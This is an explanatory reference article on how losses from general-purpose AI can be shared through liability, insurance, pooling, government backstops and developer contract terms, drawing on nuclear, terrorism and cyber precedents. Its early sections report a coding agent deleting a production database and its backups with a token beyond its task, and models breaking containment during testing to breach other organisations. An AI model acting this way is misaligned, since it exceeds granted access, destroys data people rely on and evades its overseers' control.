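# Sharing the risks of general-purpose AI: contracts, insurance and risk financing, and why none is yet mature

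## What it means to share the risk of general-purpose AI

People can use a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, for many purposes its developer did not choose. A handful of companies (the developers) train these models, and far more businesses (the deployers) use them in their own work or build them into products. A loss caused by a model can fall on the developer, a deployer, the deployer's customers, or people who never dealt with any of them. Risk sharing means settling beforehand who will pay. Shipping, aviation and nuclear power depend on it, through contracts, insurance, common funds and government guarantees. By late 2026, a small market had begun to offer some of these arrangements for AI.

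The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints the international vocabulary of risk management, which defines risk sharing as an agreed distribution of risk with other parties, through insurance or another contract. The vocabulary also cautions that how much risk the other parties actually take on can depend on how clear and reliable the arrangement is, which matters a good deal for AI.

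### One loss along the chain

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. To do this, it used an access token it found elsewhere in the company's files. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and its founder says nobody there knew that it also permitted the deletion of live data. The whole incident took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

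The damage then spread to people far removed from the model. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, documents a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer records. TechRound reported that rental staff could not match arriving customers with their bookings. Early accounts said PocketOS was relying on a three-month-old backup, but PC Gamer reported that Railway had helped resolve the problem. The lasting harm was therefore probably smaller than it first appeared, though the people affected still lost time and business.

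The chain here has at least five links. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built an agent on it, and PocketOS deployed the agent. PocketOS's customers were rental companies, and the renters at the counter probably had no idea that an AI system had anything to do with their missing car. Railway, which was outside this chain, supplied the storage.

A loss can also fall on someone outside the chain. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke containment during testing, reached the open internet and breached other organisations. A bystander in that position had no chance to negotiate over who would bear the loss, or to ask for a discount in return for bearing it.

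Insurers sort such losses by who suffers them. A first-party loss is damage to the policyholder's own data, property or income, like PocketOS's missing records. A third-party loss is money the policyholder owes to somebody else, such as compensation to a rental company that lost a weekend's trade. One event can easily produce both. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that model developers, agent builders and deployers all need cover for both.

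### Four things to do with the bill

A company facing a possible loss can keep it, shift it by contract, insure it, or arrange for a larger pool of money to cover it.

Keeping a risk is called risk retention, and the sums can be very large. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own balance sheet, while OpenAI's insurance reportedly stops at about $300 million, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. These large companies made deliberate, or at least informed, choices, but much risk is retained without a deliberate or informed choice. PocketOS retained the danger in its token without knowing about it, and a bystander retains any loss it cannot recover from someone else.

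Contracts move losses between the parties who sign them. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses of the other party. Caps tend to push losses downstream. CSIS describes AI vendors using them to pass residual risk to deployers, who pass it on to consumers. A contract cannot take away the rights of a bystander who never signed it, but it can determine which signatory ultimately pays that bystander.

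With insurance, the buyer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay losses of a defined kind up to a maximum, the limit. Much depends on how the loss is defined. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, observe that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, and each description points to a different policy. A firm may hold several policies and still not know which, if any, will cover the loss.

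The fourth option is to draw on money from beyond ordinary insurance companies. Companies that face the same danger can form a mutual, an insurer they own and whose losses they share. Investors can buy catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest, but they lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A government can provide a backstop, a commitment to pay losses above what private parties must bear. Trout and colleagues sketch a tower of coverage for the largest AI losses that combines all of these, with private insurance as the first layer.

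The borders between keeping, sharing and transferring risk are blurry. A company insured by a captive, an insurer it owns, has a policy on paper but keeps the risk unless the captive buys cover elsewhere. The 2009 edition of the international vocabulary, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Risk sharing*, classed risk transfer as a form of risk sharing, but the 2022 edition dropped that note. "Transfer" here means arranging in advance for someone else to pay some or all of a loss.

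An example with invented figures shows how the options combine. Suppose an outage like the one at PocketOS costs rental companies $500,000, and they have a good legal claim. The software company's contract caps its liability at $100,000. The company also has a liability policy with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible (the part of each claim the policyholder pays itself). The software company then pays $25,000, its insurer pays $75,000, and the rental companies bear the remaining $400,000. The policy's $1 million limit makes no difference, because the contract's cap keeps the claim well below it. The agent's builder and the model's developer pay nothing, unless the software company or its insurer can recover something from them.

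None of the four financial options would have saved the database. A token with narrower permissions or a confirmation step before deletion might have, and backups stored elsewhere would have made the loss much smaller. These measures change how likely or how severe a loss is, while the financial options change who pays for it. The two can influence each other. An insurer may require separate backups before it sells a policy, and Kunreuther (1998), in *Paying the Price*, a study of natural disaster insurance, credited insurance with the potential to reduce future losses as well as compensate for past ones. That further effect needs its own evidence, and insurance can also increase losses if insured companies grow careless.

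### Why liability insurance needs a liable party

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others, and usually the cost of defending the claim. However high its limit, the policy pays an injured party only if the policyholder is legally liable.

According to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a claimant against a technology provider typically has to show actual harm, and that the provider either negligently breached a duty of care it owed or broke a contractual obligation. The breach must also be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count in law. Many software providers also include liability waivers or limits in their terms of service.

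The harm at PocketOS is easy to show, but it is hard to say who is to blame. The agent ran a destructive command without checking what it would affect. Railway's system let a domain-management token delete everything and required no confirmation. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it. A court might blame any of the companies involved, or divide the blame among several in proportions that nobody could have predicted when the companies bought their insurance.

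Liability was clearer when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, because the airline, as deployer, had to honour it. Trout and colleagues cite this as a typical AI failure, and liability insurance with suitable wording could have covered the loss. Liability for the containment breaches is much less clear, since Stan found no settled answer on who is liable when an agent breaks into a company and no human told it to. A victim's own first-party cyber policy may be worth more to it than the developer's liability cover, because a first-party policy can pay without proof of fault.

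### What a premium pays for

In its simplest form the price of insurance has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of the capital held

Expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Expenses are the costs of selling policies, assessing buyers and handling claims. Capital is the money an insurer holds for years when claims exceed expectations, and it has a cost because the investors who supply it want a return.

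If an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, it should expect 100 losses a year, totaling $100 million, or $10,000 per firm. The actual number will vary from year to year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of that number (the usual measure of spread around an average) is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, which is just under 10 losses, or about $10 million.

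An insurer that collects $100 million for expected losses and holds $30 million of capital can therefore absorb a year three standard deviations worse than average. Claims would exceed $130 million in only one or two years out of a thousand. If investors want 8% a year on the $30 million, the capital costs $2.4 million, or $240 per firm. With expenses of, say, $1,500 per firm, the premium comes to $11,740.

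A firm would pay $11,740 to get rid of an expected loss of $10,000 because its alternatives are worse. To get the same safety by itself, it would have to keep $1 million in reserve, which at 8% costs $80,000 a year. Pooling cuts that cost of capital to $240 per firm without preventing any losses. It can do this because of the law of large numbers, by which the average loss per member becomes steadier as a pool of independent risks grows. Under the same three-standard-deviation rule for holding capital, a pool of only 100 firms would have a capital cost of about $2,400 a year per member, ten times that of a pool with 100 times as many members.

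The example assumes that the firms' losses are independent and that the insurer knows the 1% figure. If a single fault can hit many of the firms in the same year, the $30 million may be far too little. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, split the safety margin in a premium into two loadings, one for ordinary fluctuation (process risk) and one for possible error in the estimate (parameter risk). A bigger pool reduces the relative size of the first loading but not the second. If the true chance is 1.3%, average claims are $130 million, and claims in an ordinary year use up all the capital.

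Insurers typically contain their exposure with policy limits and reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. A limit caps what the insurer pays and leaves any excess loss with the policyholder. Under an excess-of-loss reinsurance contract, the original insurer bears losses up to an agreed point and the reinsurer bears those above it. Cutler and Zeckhauser found this arrangement optimal when the asymmetry between the two parties concerns the probability of a loss rather than its size. In the pool above, the insurer might pay the first $110 million of a year's claims and a reinsurer the next $20 million. The reinsurer can hold less capital against that layer than the insurer would, provided its other business, such as hurricane cover in Florida, is unlikely to suffer large losses in the same year.

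### Berliner's nine criteria

Not every risk is suited to insurance. To judge which risks are, insurance researchers most often use the nine criteria of insurability that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The descriptions below largely follow Biener and Eling, who group the first five criteria as actuarial, the next two as market and the last two as societal conditions.

1. Randomness of loss: losses happen by chance and independently of one another, and the insurer can estimate their probability.
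2. Maximum possible loss: the worst single event is one the insurer can pay for and stay solvent.
3. Average loss per event: the typical loss is moderate.
4. Loss frequency: losses of this kind happen often.
5. Information asymmetry: the buyer's better knowledge does not cause too much adverse selection (the riskiest buyers being the keenest) or moral hazard (buyers taking less care once someone else will pay).
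6. Insurance premium: the price covers the insurer's costs with an adequate return, and buyers can afford it.
7. Cover limits: the maximum payout is low enough to keep the insurer safe and high enough to be worth buying.
8. Public policy: the cover fits society's values and does not, for example, create incentives for crime.
9. Legal restrictions: the law allows insurers to sell the cover, and is reasonably stable.

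The list of criteria is not fixed. Biener and Eling replaced the fourth criterion with a requirement for a large pool of exposed members, arguing that very frequent losses are expensive to administer and therefore often a poor fit for insurance. Leung and colleagues count eight criteria and reduce them to six. The criteria also overlap, as *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* noted when it applied them to a new disease. For instance, an insurer facing a high maximum loss must hold more capital, which raises the premium and may push it beyond what buyers will pay.

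Insurers regularly cover risks that do badly on one or two of the criteria, by charging more or offering less cover. Which criterion causes problems also varies widely between markets. In Biener and Eling's review of 131 papers on insurance for poor households, 41% of the papers raised information asymmetry and only 5% raised maximum possible loss. Jia and colleagues single out both as problems for generative AI.

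### A working test of maturity

Berliner's criteria are for judging whether a risk is insurable, but a risk can look insurable for years before anyone builds a dependable market for it. This reference therefore uses its own five-part test to judge the market.

A mature market for sharing AI risk has five features. First, prices rest on evidence, either past claims or tests shown to predict losses. A premium alone proves little, because an insurer can always name a price. Second, policies use standard wording, so that buyers can compare them and courts can develop a consistent interpretation. Third, limits are in proportion to plausible losses. Fourth, there is a record of paid claims, because until a policy has been tested by a disputed loss, buyers have little evidence that it will pay. Fifth, sellers are backed by enough reinsurance or other capital to pay claims in a bad year.

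The test sets no numerical thresholds, and it needs some adjustment outside insurance. A contractual indemnity has no reinsurer, so the fifth part becomes whether the company that gave the indemnity has the money to honour it. For a government backstop, the fifth part becomes whether a legal commitment to pay is already in place when the disaster happens. Ordinary motor insurance meets all five parts of the test in most rich countries. Specialist AI policies have a visible problem with the third. CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, while litigation exposures already run into the billions.

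## How nuclear power, terrorism and cyber risks came to be insured

Insurance for a new danger normally starts with limits far below the plausible losses. American insurers offered the first nuclear plants cover for only a small fraction of what a bad accident could cost. British and American insurers each stopped covering terrorism within months of a large attack, and the first cyber policies paid for little except lawsuits. Insurance now exists for all three risks, but governments had to help with nuclear power and terrorism, and it is still uncertain who would pay for the very largest losses from any of the three.

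### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American insurers had no record of nuclear accidents on which to base prices, and a single accident might have cost more than any of them could pay. By pooling their capital, they could offer about $60 million of liability cover per plant. Utilities and reactor makers thought this was too little to risk their companies on. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the argument in Congress from the beginning was that commercial nuclear power would require limits on the liability of utilities and reactor suppliers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited that liability to $560 million per accident and committed the federal government to cover the $500 million that private insurers would not.

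In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal promise with a pool that the operators fund. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) attributes the change to worry about charity hazard, people's tendency to prepare less for a disaster when they expect the state to pay for it.

The present arrangement has three layers, and each pays only when the one below runs out. The dollar figures date from July 2025 and come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. In the first layer, the operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of US insurance and reinsurance companies. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million. At that premium, ignoring expenses and investment income, the insurers break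 even if a site suffers a full $500 million loss about once in 450 years.

Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator owes an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool has 95 reactors, so the second layer can provide about $15 billion. Suppose an accident costs the public $3.35 billion. The first layer covers $500 million, and the remaining $2.85 billion comes to $30 million per reactor. A utility with a spotless record pays the same $30 million per reactor as the one whose reactor failed. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, operators can owe a further 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total across both layers to a little over $16 billion.

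The public layer sits above that, but Congress has committed itself only to determine whether more disaster relief is required, not to pay for it. Losses can reach this layer, since compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has run to several times $16 billion.

The arrangement has been seriously tested once, by the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers then had $140 million available in the first layer. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the pool reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and litigation came to about $71 million in all, though the last lawsuit ended only in 2003. The second layer has never been used, so nobody knows how smoothly utilities would pay $158 million per reactor during a national emergency.

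All of this depends on knowing who is liable. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes nuclear liability as strict, exclusive and limited. Strict liability means that a victim need not prove carelessness. Exclusive liability means that only the operator is liable, even if a pump maker or an engineering firm contributed to the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. Many countries do it by barring claims against anyone else. American law has nearly the same effect, because a victim may still sue a supplier but the operator's insurance and the industry pool cover the supplier too. For the most serious accidents, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences. In exchange, liability is capped, and victims bear any losses above the cap if Congress does not act.

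Channelling also saves capital. If a dozen suppliers each needed their own nuclear policy, insurers would have to set aside money a dozen times for the same accident. With a single policy per site, they can commit all their available capital to it.

The trigger is equally clear. The site policy covers harm from what ANI calls the "nuclear energy hazard", and is matched by a standard nuclear exclusion in other policies. The NRC notes that all US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner's insurer knows that it does not cover a reactor accident.

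None of this pays for the reactor itself. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that operators might be unable to afford the clean-up, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual insurer, sells it. According to Trout, NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects plants and circulates good practice. When one utility did not act on INPO's warnings, INPO sent them to the company's board and the NRC, and this led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

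Trout cites commentators who found INPO very effective. It is harder to say how much of this was due to insurance, because operators also knew that one more accident could destroy public trust in the whole industry, and that the NRC would step in if they did not police themselves.

### Terrorism

Insurers had covered terrorism for decades without much thought, until bombs began to go off in financial districts. In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, causing hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Reinsurers refused to keep covering terrorist damage to commercial property in Britain, and the insurers that relied on them announced that they would exclude it too. The government and the industry were setting up a replacement for this cover when a second large bomb exploded at Bishopsgate in April 1993.

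That replacement was Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer. Member insurers sell terrorism cover along with their commercial property policies. Each insurer bears any loss up to a set amount, and Pool Re covers the rest in return for a share of the premium. If a disaster exhausts Pool Re's fund, the Treasury covers the shortfall, and Pool Re repays the Treasury out of later premiums. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this guarantee, so British property owners pay for at least part of their state protection.

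The American version came out of a much larger shock, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before then, commercial policies normally included terrorism at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money. Reinsurers bore roughly two-thirds of that, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and both they and the insurers then began to exclude terrorism.

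Banks would not lend against buildings that nobody would insure. The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby, says in *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* that more than $15 billion of deals stalled or collapsed in the 14 months before Congress acted, and it cites a White House estimate of 300,000 lost jobs. The first figure comes from the lobby's own survey, and both cover a period when the economy was weak anyway. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate that the evidence of cancelled construction projects was anecdotal. There is little doubt that some projects stopped, but the size of the damage is uncertain.

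Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most commercial property and liability policies, on terms not materially different from the rest of the policy. They may set the price, subject to state law, and customers may decline the cover. In return, the federal government shares the losses.

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism. It must have caused at least $5 million in losses, and its perpetrators must have been trying to coerce the American public or government.
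2. Insured losses from certified acts must pass $200 million in the year before any federal money flows.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible.
5. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

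An insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums and $3 billion of losses from an attack would have a deductible of $1 billion. The government would pay 80% of the other $2 billion, or $1.6 billion, and the insurer would bear $1.4 billion in total.

Afterwards the government recovers money through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. The amount it must recover depends on a figure that the Treasury recalculates every year, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. Suppose an attack causes $40 billion of insured losses and the government pays $15 billion of them. Because the total is below $58.7 billion, the Treasury must recover 140% of the $15 billion, or $21 billion. Now suppose an attack causes $90 billion of insured losses, and insurers and the government pay $45 billion each. The Treasury must then recover 140% of the difference between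 $58.7 billion and the insurers' $45 billion, or about $19 billion. Taxpayers bear the remaining $26 billion or so unless the Treasury Secretary chooses to collect more.

Congress meant the programme to last three years, to give insurers time to gather data and build their own capacity. It has extended the act four times, once after a 12-day lapse, and the current term runs to the end of 2027. On 8 December 2026 the House passed a Senate bill that would extend it to 2034, and the bill went to President Trump for signature (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The bill would leave the programme's structure unchanged.

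The clearest evidence that the federal cover is a subsidy is that insurers pay nothing for it in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service, whereas a private reinsurer would charge for it every year. The Consumer Federation of America, which wanted the act to end, put the missing premium for 2002 to 2012 at $7 billion or more, according to Carrier Management (2013). Its insurance director reached that figure by extending a Congressional Budget Office estimate of typical terrorism losses to further years, so its accuracy depends on the underlying modelling. The Treasury itself used the phrase "TRIA subsidy" in a report covered by Insurance Journal's *Bush Administration Policy Questions Need for Renewal of Federal Backstop* (2005), and predicted that removing it would lead to less cover, higher prices and fewer buyers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* compares the act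 with similar schemes in other rich countries and reports signs of moral hazard among American insurers. That is weaker evidence, since those countries also differ in their insurers and in the threats they face.

The property lobby answers that the act costs taxpayers almost nothing, and the government has so far paid no claims under it, because the Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. But a free guarantee has value even in years without claims. Insurers collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, by a U.S. Treasury estimate that excludes captives, while the government carried much of the risk of an extreme year without charging a fee. Successive extensions have reduced the subsidy by raising the loss at which federal payments start and cutting the federal share.

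The act has succeeded in getting people insured, with between 60% and 80% of policyholders having terrorism cover, depending on how one counts. But it has not created a private market, and the Congressional Research Service sees little apparent success in finding a longer-term private solution. Insurers still make no separate charge for roughly a third of the cover, which suggests that they are not pricing it carefully. The act may also do little to cover nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, which are the most likely to cause enormous losses, because the underlying private policies often exclude them and the government only reimburses insurers for claims they pay.

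### Cyber attacks

Cyber insurance developed without a founding statute. AIG and a few other companies began selling policies against hacking in the late 1990s. These mostly covered what a company owed to others after a security failure, rather than its own lost data or business. At the same time, conventional insurers were narrowing their general policies. The American industry's standard liability wording stated in 2001 that electronic data was not tangible property, and a 2004 revision excluded the loss of data outright. Businesses that had assumed their general policy would cover a computer disaster now had a reason to buy a separate one.

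From 2003, California required companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, and the other states eventually did the same. A breach became an event with a date, a count of affected records, and a bill for letters, lawyers and credit monitoring. Insurers could cover such an event much more easily than the general risk of being hacked.

Large amounts of cyber risk nevertheless stayed in policies that insurers had sold for other purposes. The cost became clear on 27 June 2017, when malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost the use of some 40,000 computers and estimated its losses at $1.4 billion.

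Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered damage to data and software from any cause the policies did not exclude. Its insurers, including ACE American, argued that NotPetya was a hostile or warlike action by a government, which the policies excluded. In *Merck v. ACE*, a New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that courts had always applied the exclusion's language to traditional warfare, and that insurers had not changed it despite seeing many cyber attacks by states. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, so that court never ruled on the question, and courts elsewhere remain free to decide it differently.

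The first ruling came more than four years after the attack, a long wait for any company relying on insurance to restart a factory. Insurers were also in a difficult position, because they were liable for a worldwide event under policies with outdated war wording.

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers cover many of the world's unusual risks, acted before the courts ruled. In 2019 it ordered that every policy written there state whether it covered or excluded cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020 and extending to other kinds in stages. This ended what insurers call silent cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. In 2022 Lloyd's told its members to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from dedicated cyber policies too. Buyers now had clearer policies, but those policies no longer covered the worst case. Trout and colleagues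 think AI is now going through the same silent phase, with most of the exposure falling under cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't price it.

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, estimated worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion for 2024. After more than 25 years, cyber insurance is an established but modest market. In the United States alone, commercial insurance eligible for TRIA brought in $327 billion of premiums in 2025, more than 20 times as much.

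The United States has no government scheme like Pool Re to back cyber insurance. TRIA can apply, since the Treasury confirmed in 2016 that cyber policies are eligible, but only to a certified act of terrorism. It is doubtful that NotPetya would have qualified, because TRIA requires an effort to coerce Americans or their government and the attack's apparent target was Ukraine. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute, argued in a submission to the Treasury that terrorism is probably a fraction of what companies buy cyber insurance for. FDD (2026) calls for a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, also asks whether a scheme designed for physical terrorism can realistically serve as a backstop for a catastrophic cyber attack. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office recommended that federal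 agencies assess whether catastrophic cyber risk called for a federal insurance response. Four years later, insurers still handle the worst cases mainly by excluding them.

### What insurers' files taught anaesthetists

Claims records can have uses beyond pricing. In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine, because their mistakes tended to kill patients or cause brain damage. No single hospital, and hardly any insurer, saw enough of these mistakes to find a pattern. From 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists sent doctors to insurers' offices to read the files of closed malpractice cases and record in a standard format what had gone wrong.

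When the Closed Claims Project had assembled some 1,500 claims, about a third involved respiratory problems, and in 85% of the respiratory cases the patient died or suffered brain damage. Most of these cases resulted from too little ventilation, a breathing tube placed in the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, or difficulty inserting the tube. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of the cases involving poor ventilation or a misplaced tube. Devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath were just becoming practical, and the society added them to its standards.

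Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths and with making insurance easier to get. It deserves only part of the credit for the fall, because Harvard's hospitals had adopted monitoring standards before the project published its main results, and the new devices would have spread to some extent without it. Closed claims also cannot by themselves establish a rate of death or measure its decline, because they show how patients came to harm but not how many operations went well. Even so, the project used files that insurers already had to find causes of harm that doctors could act on, and it needed neither a statute nor public money.

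### Which of the conditions AI meets

Nuclear power comes closest to having everything a risk-sharing scheme could want. The other two have managed with less.

| Condition | Nuclear power (US) | Terrorism (US) | Cyber (US) | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable payers | Reactor operators | Commercial insurers and, through surcharges, their customers | Companies that choose to buy | Few developers, very many deployers |
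| Definable trigger | Harm from nuclear energy | Certification by the Treasury | Breach or security failure, with war in dispute | None agreed |
| Settled liability or a mandate | Both | Insurers must offer cover | Partial, through breach laws | Neither |
| State support for extreme losses | Congress decides afterwards | Yes, up to $100 billion a year | Only if the attack counts as terrorism | None of its own |

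AI best meets the first condition. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a government could easily identify whom to charge. But a pool of three would spread a large loss poorly. Charging $158 million for each of the 95 reactors can raise $15 billion. To raise the same sum, three developers would owe $5 billion each, and one of them would probably be the company whose model had failed.

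A trigger for coverage is harder to define for AI than for nuclear power. Radiation is easy to detect and has few possible sources, while the same AI loss can fit several kinds of policy. Trout has suggested defining a "Critical AI Occurrence" by factors such as the money lost, the type of technical failure and the infrastructure affected. No insurer or government has yet had to apply that definition to a real event, and *Merck v. ACE* shows that a few words in a policy can decide whether a large loss is covered.

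The law on AI liability is no more developed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's responsibility is fairly clear under its home country's law, but the upstream developer's remains unsettled. The European Union proposed but did not adopt an AI liability directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. An insurance mandate could get cover bought and sold while the courts settle the remaining liability questions, as TRIA did for terrorism by requiring insurers to offer cover. Compulsory insurance for AI developers is so far only a proposal, made by Trout among others.

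The cyber insurance market grew without state support for extreme losses, so AI insurance could too. But insurers would probably exclude the worst events, as they already do in cyber policies, and existing public schemes would cover little of what they excluded. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) covers acts that one or more people commit in order to coerce others. It might cover an attack by terrorists who used an AI model, but it almost certainly would not cover the damage if a model broke out of a test and harmed a hospital's systems with no human directing it.

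## What contracts between AI developers and their customers do with losses

Nearly every business that uses a general-purpose AI model already has a risk-sharing arrangement, because it accepted the developer's terms when it signed up. In published terms, the developer typically limits its liability, promises little about how well the model will work, and refuses to pay for knock-on losses. It makes one generous exception, for claims that the model infringed somebody's copyright.

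### The cap

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side can owe the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 sets nearly the same cap, counting the 12 months before the event that caused the loss. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same cap in the version dated 1 January 2026. Google Cloud also caps its liability, through general terms that cover its other cloud products too.

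A cap based on fees already paid is lowest for a new customer. A company that spends $50,000 a month and suffers a large loss at the end of its second month can recover at most $100,000, whatever it planned to spend that year. Fees are also a poor measure of potential losses. Using a model to read an application for a $500,000 loan might cost a few cents.

Some users get even less. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* cap its liability to a merchant at a flat $1,000. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

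OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence (carelessness far more serious than the ordinary kind), wilful misconduct or its indemnities. Anthropic makes a written exception only for indemnities, and applies its cap to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. California's Civil Code, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. But a customer harmed by gross negligence still has a clearer basis for recovering more than the cap from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

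### No promise that the answers are right

The cap only limits how much a customer can recover. To recover anything, the customer normally has to show that the developer broke a promise or a legal duty, and the developers promise very little. Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it does not promise accurate content either. Google Cloud warns that its generative services may produce inaccurate or offensive output, and that it did not design them to meet a customer's legal or regulatory obligations.

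A cloud company can promise that a server will be available 99.9% of the time because both sides can measure availability. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model's answers are right across every use a customer might find for it. A developer could make a narrower promise, such as a maximum error rate on one type of invoice, but none of these three companies does so in its standard terms.

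The customer therefore has to check the output. Anthropic requires its customers to decide where a human should review the model's work, and to warn their own users not to rely on its factual statements without checking them.

Customers who use agents take on responsibility for the agents' actions as well as their answers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf. Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions and for deciding which data and systems the agent may reach. If PocketOS had bought its coding agent directly from a developer on terms like these, it would have found it very hard to blame the developer for the deleted database.

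### Losses that follow from other losses

Contract law has long distinguished the immediate cost of a failure from its consequences. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was slow to deliver its broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The court would not make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft.

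Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude liability for indirect damages, even foreseeable ones. Anthropic's exclusion covers lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, along with the cost of buying a substitute, and OpenAI's includes lost profits.

Lost profits and goodwill make up most of the loss in many AI failures. Suppose a shop's sales agent insults customers for a day before anyone notices. The shop's direct loss may be little more than what it paid to use the model that day, and the rest is lost sales and goodwill. The shop's lawyer could argue that Anthropic's list of excluded losses includes lost profits only when they are indirect, because the list appears in a clause about indirect damages. An arbitrator would decide, because both Anthropic and OpenAI require binding arbitration of disputes. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers, and insurers looking for evidence of what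 AI failures cost, would learn little from the result.

OpenAI allows claims for indirect losses if it breaches its security commitments or its duty of confidentiality, but those breaches do not lift the cap. A customer that pays $100,000 a year might lose $3 million because OpenAI failed to secure the customer's records. It could claim the full $3 million, but would recover only $100,000 unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

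### The exception for copyright

Developers cover much more of the loss when a third party sues the customer over intellectual property. In December 2023 Anthropic announced new terms that included an indemnity for such claims, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make similar promises. If a photographer sues an advertising agency over a picture that a model generated, the developer takes over the defence and pays the damages or the settlement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI caps what it will pay.

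It makes sense for developers to treat copyright differently. They chose the training data, and customers cannot inspect it. Developers also have to argue the same legal questions in their own cases, so defending a customer adds less work than it might seem. In 2023, the fear of copyright suits was also a good reason for a cautious company not to buy their products.

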